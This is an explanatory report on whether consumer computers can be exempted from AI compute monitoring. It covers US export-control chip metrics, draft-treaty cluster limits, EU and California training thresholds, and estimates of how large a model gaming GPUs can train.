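# Whether consumer computers can be exempted from compute monitoring, and when exemptions would fail

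## What compute monitoring is and why home computers are left out

Compute monitoring is any scheme that lets a public authority learn who holds powerful AI chips or how the holders use them. It can involve a register of chips, a duty to report large projects, inspections of data centres, or a mechanism inside the chip itself. The idea drew attention in the early 2020s because the most capable AI models take so much computing power ("compute") to build that few organisations have enough.

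Proposals for compute monitoring usually include a consumer exemption, a rule that excludes hardware sold to ordinary people, or groups of chips below a set size, from monitoring. An exempt machine is a computer or small group of chips that the rule excludes. The rule's safety depends on what an exempt machine can do, which changes from year to year.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs a large amount of data through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question. Developers also train existing models further, by fine-tuning them on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which is called post-training.

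A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one operation on a decimal number, and the total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the equivalent of the car's speed.

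Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform up to 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a real training run achieves about 30 per cent of that speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 1,070 years to perform 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the threshold in European law. Ten thousand H100s would need about 39 days.

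A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A company with hundreds of millions of users does need a great many chips to run its model, and over the model's life this can take far more compute than training did. Someone running a single copy for private use needs only the small cluster. Most monitoring schemes therefore target training, which is large enough to detect.

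### Why chips are easier to watch than software

A developer needs algorithms and data as well as compute, but algorithms and data are information. Once somebody publishes a method or a dataset, anyone can copy it, and no authority can recall the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Trained models are hard to control for the same reason, since their weights are files that can be copied.

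Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on the physical properties of chips and the small number of firms that make them. Large collections of chips are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and find their speed in the specifications. Very few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Two years later, Barnett still found the supply chain extremely concentrated, with the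 vast majority of AI computing power in relatively few large data centres.

Even at this scale, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs also don't show which models the chips are training, so an authority has to get that information from the operator or the hardware.

In the mildest form of monitoring, analysts use only public information about chip purchases, buildings and power supplies to estimate which companies and states could train a frontier model. A stronger form requires developers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report large training runs. An international registry of AI chips is stronger still. The most ambitious idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss is privacy-preserving workload monitoring, in which the regulator would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps as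 a single bit of information. Barnett wants new chips to carry a tamper-resistant location tracker and to stop working unless their location can be verified. Prototypes of such mechanisms exist, but Barnett judges that they cannot yet withstand an attack by a state.

### The laws in force

Existing law is much less strict than this. It relies mainly on training thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, and it leaves developers to count their own compute.

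The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, still sets this threshold, which the Commission must amend when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Under *Article 52*, the company behind the model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not be classified as posing a systemic risk. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to its guidance.

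California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. The text in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislators evidently saw that the threshold might not hold, because they warn in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant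 catastrophic risk in future and may call for further legislation.

New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies disclose how they manage risk and public bodies check the disclosures. This approach monitors companies and their models, and involves hardware only in that developers must add up their own computing operations.

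The United States came closer to monitoring hardware in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence, location and total power of very large clusters. The cluster threshold, the combined chip speed above which companies had to report, was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. US export controls also apply to hardware. In 2024 they targeted the most advanced data-centre chips, though they can also cover the fastest gaming cards. Officials can learn from an export licence who is buying a chip, but not what the buyer computes with it.

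None of these laws has an authority watch what people do on their home computers. SB 53 puts its duties on frontier developers. The AI Act explicitly excludes private users. Under Article 2(10), in the original text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the obligations of "deployers" do not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Recital 13* defines "deployer" the same way in the current version. The exclusion covers only users, so a hobbyist who trained a model above 10^25 FLOP at home and put it on the market could still have a provider's duties. That training would take an H100 a thousand years, so the case is not a practical concern.

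The consumer exemption in present law is therefore mostly a by-product of high thresholds. They are so far above what a household can compute that legislators never had to decide whether to monitor home computers. They would have to decide under a scheme that tracked chips directly, and proposals for such schemes exempt consumers deliberately.

### The case for exempting consumers

Privacy is the most obvious reason to exempt home computers. People use them for banking, politics and much of their private correspondence, so a record of what a machine computes can expose much of its owner's life. Sastry and colleagues worry about privacy even in data centres, though the customers there are mostly companies.

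They also worry about the economic cost. The digital economy makes up around a tenth of US economic output, and it has grown partly because nobody needs permission to write or run a program. Home computers are also too numerous to inspect in person. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. In 2023, only about 140 data centres in the world were in the largest size class, above 100 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit all of those, but to monitor every household with a gaming computer it would have to rely on software or hardware that reports on its owner.

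Such a system could also be abused. Thieves could target the central store of information about everyone's computing, hackers could hijack the remote off-switches, and a government could use both to suppress dissent. Any compute monitoring carries these risks, but they grow with the number of people it covers.

The objections about privacy and power apply no matter how dangerous AI becomes, but those about cost and numbers would weaken if monitoring became cheap and automatic. All of these objections concern the harm monitoring would do, so they are not evidence that unmonitored computers are harmless.

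The first of Sastry and colleagues' five guardrails for compute governance is to "exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance". They reason that regulators can tell risky computing from the rest by its scale. At early 2024 cloud prices, 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million, more than any consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford.

They caution that consumer hardware and worrying AI computation may become harder to separate. Nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, although doing so on a massively decentralised scale was technically infeasible when they wrote. They therefore ask regulators to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and concede that governments may come to depend more on tools other than compute governance.

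A much stricter proposal also leaves home computers out of monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and brings every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. But Scher and colleagues warn that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, which they take to be the historical trend, ordinary consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous".

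Their answer is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper, and they would rather ban whole lines of scientific work than monitor home computers. They consider extending the monitoring to consumer computers but reject it in one sentence, saying it is unclear whether anyone could do it and that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They do not argue either point there, so the sentence is better evidence of their position than of what is technically possible.

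### What has to be true for the exemption to be safe

Whether an exemption is safe depends on which models count as dangerous, and Barnett defines these broadly. A model is dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to build a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. The last condition matters most for home computers. Under it, a model that behaves well at release is already dangerous if its users could make it so by post-training.

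Barnett's paper concerns governments that may one day want to restrain AI development, and it holds that a training threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and while the models that people can train below the threshold remain harmless. Barnett then describes how this could break down. Developers could spread one training run over many small clusters. Algorithms could improve until a single consumer GPU was enough to train a dangerous model. Or somebody could release or steal the weights of a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored hardware. Turned around and applied to home computers, these failures give the conditions on which a consumer exemption rests:

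1. An exempt machine cannot train a dangerous model in a practicable time.
2. No dangerous model is available that an exempt machine can run. This covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as well as stolen ones.
3. Exempt machines cannot usefully be combined, so that many owners together, or one owner with many machines, cannot do what a single machine cannot.

All three have to hold. If any one fails, the exemption could let unmonitored users obtain dangerous models, and other defences would have to contain the harm.

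The conditions are hard to check because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about their own thresholds and set them low because of it. Barnett adds that nobody can tell what a model will be capable of before it is trained, so governments may discover the limit only after someone has crossed it.

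## How the line between exempt and monitored hardware is drawn

A consumer exemption needs a test that an exporter, a shopkeeper or an inspector can apply without knowing how much compute a dangerous model requires. Governments and researchers have used four criteria: the speed of a chip, the market its maker sells it to, the combined speed of a group of chips, and the identity of the buyer. Each criterion misses some cases, so real designs combine them.

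US export controls contain the most developed legal rules for separating AI chips from consumer hardware. They aim to keep computing power from China and do not apply when an American shop sells a card to a local customer. But to write them, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to define the difference between an AI chip and a gaming card (a GPU for a home computer).

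### Chip speed

Most AI computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The US rules count each of these steps as two operations, and MacTOPS is the number of steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP) is then

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the bit length in the formula compensates for this. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gets the same 4,800 TPP as one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits.

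*Semiconductor Articles Declaration v.2* (2026), from the customs broker A.N. Deringer, reproduces the counting rules. A chip's score, called TPP, is the highest speed the maker claims multiplied by the bit length, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The score excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros ("sparsity"), so advertised figures can mislead. If a card is advertised at 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, and half of that speed comes from skipping zeros, it scores 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 TPP, about a quarter of an H100's score.

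The main threshold in the export rules is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30 per cent of an H100's. The rules also use a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to cover some smaller chips with lower TPP.

Anyone with a chip's datasheet can do this calculation, and relabelling the chip doesn't change the result. But chip designers can design chips to stay under a published threshold. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, lists the chips that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China. One is the RTX 4090D, a version of what was then Nvidia's top gaming card.

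The score also leaves out memory, which limits the size of the model a chip can hold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 gaming cards have 16 and 32. Scher and colleagues still use TPP in their draft agreement because they think memory and other features matter less overall than operations per second.

A speed test can also cover kinds of chip that regulators did not have in mind. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that the rules of 2022 and 2023 had begun to cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to need an expedited one. BIS probably didn't intend to cover CPUs, since it left them off the list for the AI chip rule but named them in a separate,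 broader control that it updated at the same time.

The cause was that designers have put units for multiplying matrices into the CPU itself. Engineers usually run a model's arithmetic on a specialised AI chip, but moving the data there takes time and the code is harder to write. The Intel processors are made for data centres, and CSET reported no laptop processor above the threshold. But CSET expects the share of CPUs above the threshold to grow, and if the threshold never changed, household processors would presumably exceed it too.

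CSET also found the score hard to work out for CPUs, because makers rarely publish their operations per second. CSET had to calculate that figure by multiplying the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. A processor with 60 cores, each performing 2,000 eight-bit operations per cycle, scores 2,880 TPP at 3 billion cycles per second but only 1,920 TPP at 2 billion. Real processors have a base speed and a faster "boost" speed, and BIS had not said which one to use.

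### The maker's market

If the controls depended only on speed, they would cover the best gaming cards, which score above 4,800 TPP. BIS dealt with this in October 2023. It adjusted the performance thresholds, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the agency also introduced an exemption for chips in consumer applications.

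The exemption is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which lets an exporter send a controlled chip to China after notifying BIS, without applying for a full licence. According to the regulation's text in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, a chip is excluded only if it is both "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" and above the upper performance thresholds. A gaming card above 4,800 TPP can therefore qualify because it isn't designed or marketed for data centres, and a data-centre chip can qualify if it is slow enough, as Intel's 13 processors apparently did.

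The notice procedure doesn't suit retail sales. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and a datasheet or similar document showing whether the maker designs and markets the chip for data centres or for consumers. Each notice can name only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. An exporter therefore can't use a single notice to stock a chain of shops, and most consumers buy their cards from shops.

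*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advised BIS to keep the marketing-based distinction for now, even though the way a card is advertised has no effect on what it can compute. The paper cites news reports that Chinese workshops were fitting gaming cards with better memory or rebuilding them in a shape that suits a data centre. But precise technical definitions are very hard to protect against designers who build around them, and IAPS knew of no proposed definition that was good enough. The RTX 4090D shows that a company can trim a chip to fit a numerical limit. The same company would presumably struggle to sell chips to data centres in quantity without marketing them to data centres.

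IAPS wants BIS to eventually replace the label with a technical definition. Until then, it wants BIS to deny the exception to buyers on US restriction lists and to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. To apply the condition on gaming cards, officials would have to judge what a card can do, which the label lets them avoid.

For now, commercial incentives help keep gaming cards out of data centres. IAPS found that a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times more theoretical speed per dollar. Makers therefore lose revenue when a data centre buys gaming cards instead. Nvidia's driver licence forbids data-centre use of many of its gaming cards, and the company has artificially limited the AI performance of some. Data-centre chips have also been improving faster than gaming cards. IAPS warns that all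 this could reverse, particularly if gaming cards became the only way for American firms to sell AI hardware to China.

### The buyer

The export rules also depend on who is buying. A company with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it will use them in another country. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now judges applications to export certain chips to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal.

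A buyer test can stop a risky customer from getting a chip that others are allowed to buy. But it depends on the seller knowing who is behind the order, and a customer can evade it through a front company or by renting computing power abroad. BIS responded to both problems with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the customer is headquartered in the US and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

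The new rule restricts rented computing based on both the customer and the size of the cluster. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt.

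The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power each buyer could receive. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a licence exception for small orders would have allowed a single buyer outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries to receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The consumer exception is older than the Diffusion Rule, and the marketing test is still in use. Under the November rule, a factory that makes an advanced chip for an unapproved designer must still presume that it is a controlled chip "designed or marketed" for data centres, and BIS has left fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

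A test based on the buyer would be awkward for a domestic exemption, because a shop that sells a gaming card over the counter knows little about the customer and nothing about their plans for it. To learn more, the shop would have to keep the kind of records that the exemption is meant to make unnecessary.

### The size of the cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit for groups of chips. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or any mix of chips whose TPP scores add up to 253,440 (16 × 15,840). Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would every supercomputer. The *Summary* of the agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded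 university laboratory.

The figure of 16 is a compromise between several aims. It fits the agreement's training thresholds, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP even under optimistic assumptions. Scher and colleagues think the training people could do on so few chips in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided the agreement also restricts research into better methods. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025.

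The limit depends on what governments could enforce as well as what is safe, and the difficulty of detecting small groups of chips pushes it up. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres of 100,000 chips easily and those of 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible to enforce, and they expect even 16 to be a challenge. However, they allow that the limit might have to come down to eight.

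A cluster limit needs a rule for which chips count together, or an owner could avoid it by spreading a hundred H100s over ten rooms. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues picked 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The draft also bars owners from splitting a cluster to get under the limit or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

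Some of these tests would be easier for an inspector to apply than others. Location and connection speed are physical facts, but whether distant machines are working on one task depends on how people use them, which an inspector can't tell from seeing an ordinary graphics card in an ordinary house. The location test is easier to check, but it covers too much. Read literally, it could apply to a gaming café with fifty top-end computers, or to the stockroom of a shop that sells them.

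Individual chip sales are another weak point, because a private person could buy chips one at a time and build an unmonitored cluster. Governments would therefore have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered requiring all such chips to be registered but did not include this in their proposal. They expect few H100-class chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new ones.

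Whether consumer hardware is exempt depends largely on how the agreement defines "AI chip". Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they try to avoid needing one for clusters by measuring total computing capacity. But other articles of the draft rely on the term, requiring governments to track every newly produced AI chip until it is installed in a monitored cluster and to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. The draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", lists GPUs among them, and adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. It leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex. If the annex included gaming cards, governments would have to track each new one from the factory, and the exemption for small clusters would do little for their buyers.

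### How many gaming cards make a cluster

MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Most consumer machines would therefore have between 1,584 and 5,280 TPP, and it would take between 48 and 160 of them to reach the 253,440 TPP limit. The best gaming cards are at the fast end of this range. They exceed the 4,800 TPP export threshold, so 53 of them are always enough to exceed the limit.

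No ordinary household owns 48 top gaming cards, but they would cost much less than the $500,000 needed for H100s with the same TPP. If gaming cards give three to six times more speed for the money, as IAPS estimated, they would cost roughly $80,000 to $170,000, plus the computers to hold them. Prices have changed since that estimate, so this is only a rough figure. Still, judging the limit by the price of H100s overstates how much it protects against a determined hobbyist or a small company.

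The count falls as cards improve, because the limit is fixed. The table starts from a card a third as fast as an H100.

| Speed of a top gaming card | TPP per card | Cards to reach 16 H100-equivalents | Cards to reach one H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,280 | 48 | 3 |
| 2 times faster | 10,560 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 times faster | 15,840 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 times faster | 42,240 | 6 | 1 |
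| 16 times faster | 84,480 | 3 | 1 |
| 48 times faster | 253,440 | 1 | 1 |

If card speeds doubled every two years (an illustrative assumption, not a forecast), a single card would reach the cluster limit after about 11 years. But the duty to monitor sales starts above one H100-equivalent, which a single card would reach in only a little over three years. From then on, governments would have to monitor sales of individual gaming cards or raise the threshold. The faster improvement of data-centre chips would not delay this, because the draft measures everything against a fixed benchmark, the H100 from 2022.

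### The "eight GPUs" dispute and desktop AI machines

A limit below 16 has caused more argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They suggest that international monitoring might begin at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, this is twice the limit the book mentions as clearly safe, and is probably still safe for some time.

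"Eight GPUs" is easy to misread because the GPU most people know is a gaming card. Eight gaming cards, each with a third of an H100's performance, total 42,240 TPP, while eight H100s total 126,720. Even under the book's limit, someone could own 24 such gaming cards without being monitored.

The book's online material tried to reassure readers by stating that H100s are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, meaning consumer CPUs. Critics objected that this was the wrong comparison because monitoring would affect gaming cards long before it affected CPUs, and even in a laptop most of the computing power is in the graphics processor.

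One contributor to the material largely accepted the point about gaming cards, writing that an H100 is probably less than ten times better than a top consumer GPU and perhaps 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops. The contributor still defended the comparison with ordinary computers, arguing that it indicates how much a treaty would burden the public. The contributor considered a ban on the best gaming cards tolerable, but thought a ban on laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

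The critics were right about the hardware. The contributor also concedes, in their defence, that the exemption protects ordinary computers but that the public could give up the fastest gaming cards if necessary. Someone who hears that a treaty would leave home computers alone might not expect this limit.

Nvidia also sells desktop hardware specifically for AI, which the contributor noted is often within a factor of three of data-centre GPUs on most measures. At a third of an H100's performance or more, such a machine exceeds the 4,800 TPP export threshold. But it could count as a consumer product under the wording of the US exception, because Nvidia advertises it for use on a desk, albeit for AI. A single machine is also far below 16 H100-equivalents. The contributor expected the treaty's technical body to class such hardware as AI chips, but held this opinion weakly. Under the draft agreement,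 that decision would oblige governments to track each new machine's chips from the factory, even if the buyer wanted only one machine for a home office.

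## How large a model a consumer computer can train

An exempt machine's speed determines how much training it can do. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, so anyone who calculates a safety margin has to assume a figure.

### Compute and time

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The compute needed to train one is roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

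where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

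The time this takes is

training time = training compute ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved)

Training always uses less than 100 per cent of a chip's peak speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s then perform 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Training is more than three times faster under them than under those of Sastry and colleagues, who assume 30 per cent and 16-bit numbers.

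A single machine a fifth as fast as an H100 has one eightieth of that cluster's speed, so in two years it would perform about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP. The 10^24 FLOP that the draft agreement prohibits is 80 times as much, the European threshold of 10^25 is 800 times as much, and California's threshold of 10^26 is 8,000 times as much.

### What current machines can do

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, is very close to this imaginary machine. Nvidia gives its 8-bit speed as 419 trillion FLOP/s, or 21 per cent of an H100's. The card came out in January 2025 but may stay at the top for some time, since leaks reported in TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) suggest the next generation is more than a year away. The RTX 5090's 8-bit speed is 27 per cent higher than the RTX 4090's, a modest gain compared with that of the RTX 4090, which more than doubled the 16-bit speed of the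 card before it.

The table uses the same assumptions as before, 8-bit numbers and half of top speed.

| Machine | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP in two years | Times short of 10^24 | Times short of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an RTX 5090 Laptop GPU | about 225 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 140 | 14,000 |
| Desktop with an RTX 5080 | 225 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 140 | 14,000 |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 419 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 76 | 7,600 |
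| Nvidia DGX Station | about 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6 | 630 |

The laptop figure is an estimate. The laptop RTX 5090 has a smaller chip than the desktop RTX 5090, and HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* lists its faster version at about the same peak AI speed as the desktop RTX 5080.

The RTX 5090's score under the US export rules overstates its speed in normal training. The score is based on the card's fastest setting, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704, or 42 per cent of an H100's. Training normally keeps running totals at 32-bit precision, and Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they do this. If somebody found a way to train well with less precise totals, the card could perform 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in two years.

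Using 4-bit numbers also speeds up training. In a test on one RTX 5090, *Quartet II* (2026) reached 52,000 tokens per second with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, 185 per cent of the 16-bit speed. By the formula above, that rate gives 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two years. Larger models should gain more, because about 60 per cent of the time in this test went on operations that the 4-bit method doesn't speed up. But even at half of its full 4-bit speed, the card would do only about one-nineteenth of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Using 4-bit numbers also wouldn't help a trainer stay under the draft agreement's thresholds, because the agreement counts low-precision operations in full.

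The DGX Station, a desktop tower for AI developers, is a much more serious case. It is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and draws up to 1,600 watts, the limit of an ordinary North American outlet according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026). One machine would reach 10^22 FLOP in 46 days. Nvidia lets owners link two, and a pair would reach about a third of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

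Few households will buy a GB300 DGX Station, but a company or a wealthy individual could. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* reports a price of $92,887 for Supermicro's version, and ServeTheHome regards the machine as more of a server for a small team. If an exemption covers everything below the draft agreement's cluster limit, the exemption's margin is closer to 6 than to 76.

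### What that much compute buys

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, an RTX 5090 could train a 2-billion-parameter model in a month or a 10-billion-parameter one in two years. Developers often train small models on far more tokens, which makes the models better for their size but takes longer.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
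| A model at the level of GPT-2, with 2026 methods | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2.4 days |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 48 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 450 years |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 760 years |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^26 | 35,000 years |

The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025, come from Scher and colleagues. They note that many models lack public data on training compute, so the last row stands in for a recent frontier model. It uses Sastry and colleagues' more cautious assumptions about chip speed.

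A home computer can now easily train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019. Training GPT-2 originally cost OpenAI about $43,000. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports spending three hours and about $73 on eight H100s to train a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. According to the records of Karpathy's program, nanochat, the run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. Image generators can be just as cheap to train. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes one that took 149 hours and about $49 on a single RTX 4090.

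In a run at Tsinghua University, Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained a language model of 2 billion parameters from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using only RTX 5090 cards. Its average score on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge was close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The run took 22,514 GPU-hours, which they price at $6,900. By the same accounting, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B would cost over $1.5 million to train.

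The price covers only the final run, not data preparation, failed and exploratory runs, staff, or the network between the machines. It is based on a rate of 31 cents per card per hour, which Luo and colleagues estimated by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. Anyone repeating the work would first have to find the cards, because Nvidia's licence terms keep them off most public rental services.

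Luo and colleagues used servers with a fast data-centre network, with 24 cards for the first stage and 96 for the second. The second stage would have broken the draft agreement's cluster limit, and the whole run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the agreement requires approval. But a version trained with less computing, which beat Alibaba's older Qwen2-1.5B, took 14,262 GPU-hours. One card could do that much computing in about 20 months.

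The run also supports the assumption of 50 per cent. Each card sustained 238 trillion FLOP/s in the first stage, which is 57 per cent of its top 8-bit speed, and 192 trillion in the second, which is 46 per cent.

### Memory

To train a model, a computer has to hold in memory the model's weights, a correction for each weight, two running averages that smooth each correction, and the intermediate results for the text it is processing. At the usual precision, the averages alone take 8 bytes per weight, or 12 gigabytes for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

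Software can get around much of this limit on gaming cards. Schultheis and Alistarh (*LLMQ*, 2025) started with a 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card that ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters. They stored the averages at lower precision and had the card recalculate intermediate results instead of keeping them. They then moved most of the remaining data into the computer's main memory, so the card held only two layers of the model at a time, one in use and one being transferred.

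With these changes, the same card could train a model of 7 billion parameters at 70 per cent of its top speed. The transfers added little time because they happened while the card was calculating. The computer needed about 54 gigabytes of main memory, which Schultheis and Alistarh consider the limit of a high-end gaming PC. Moving data to a solid-state drive would allow larger models, but the card would have to wait for the drive, which is much slower than main memory.

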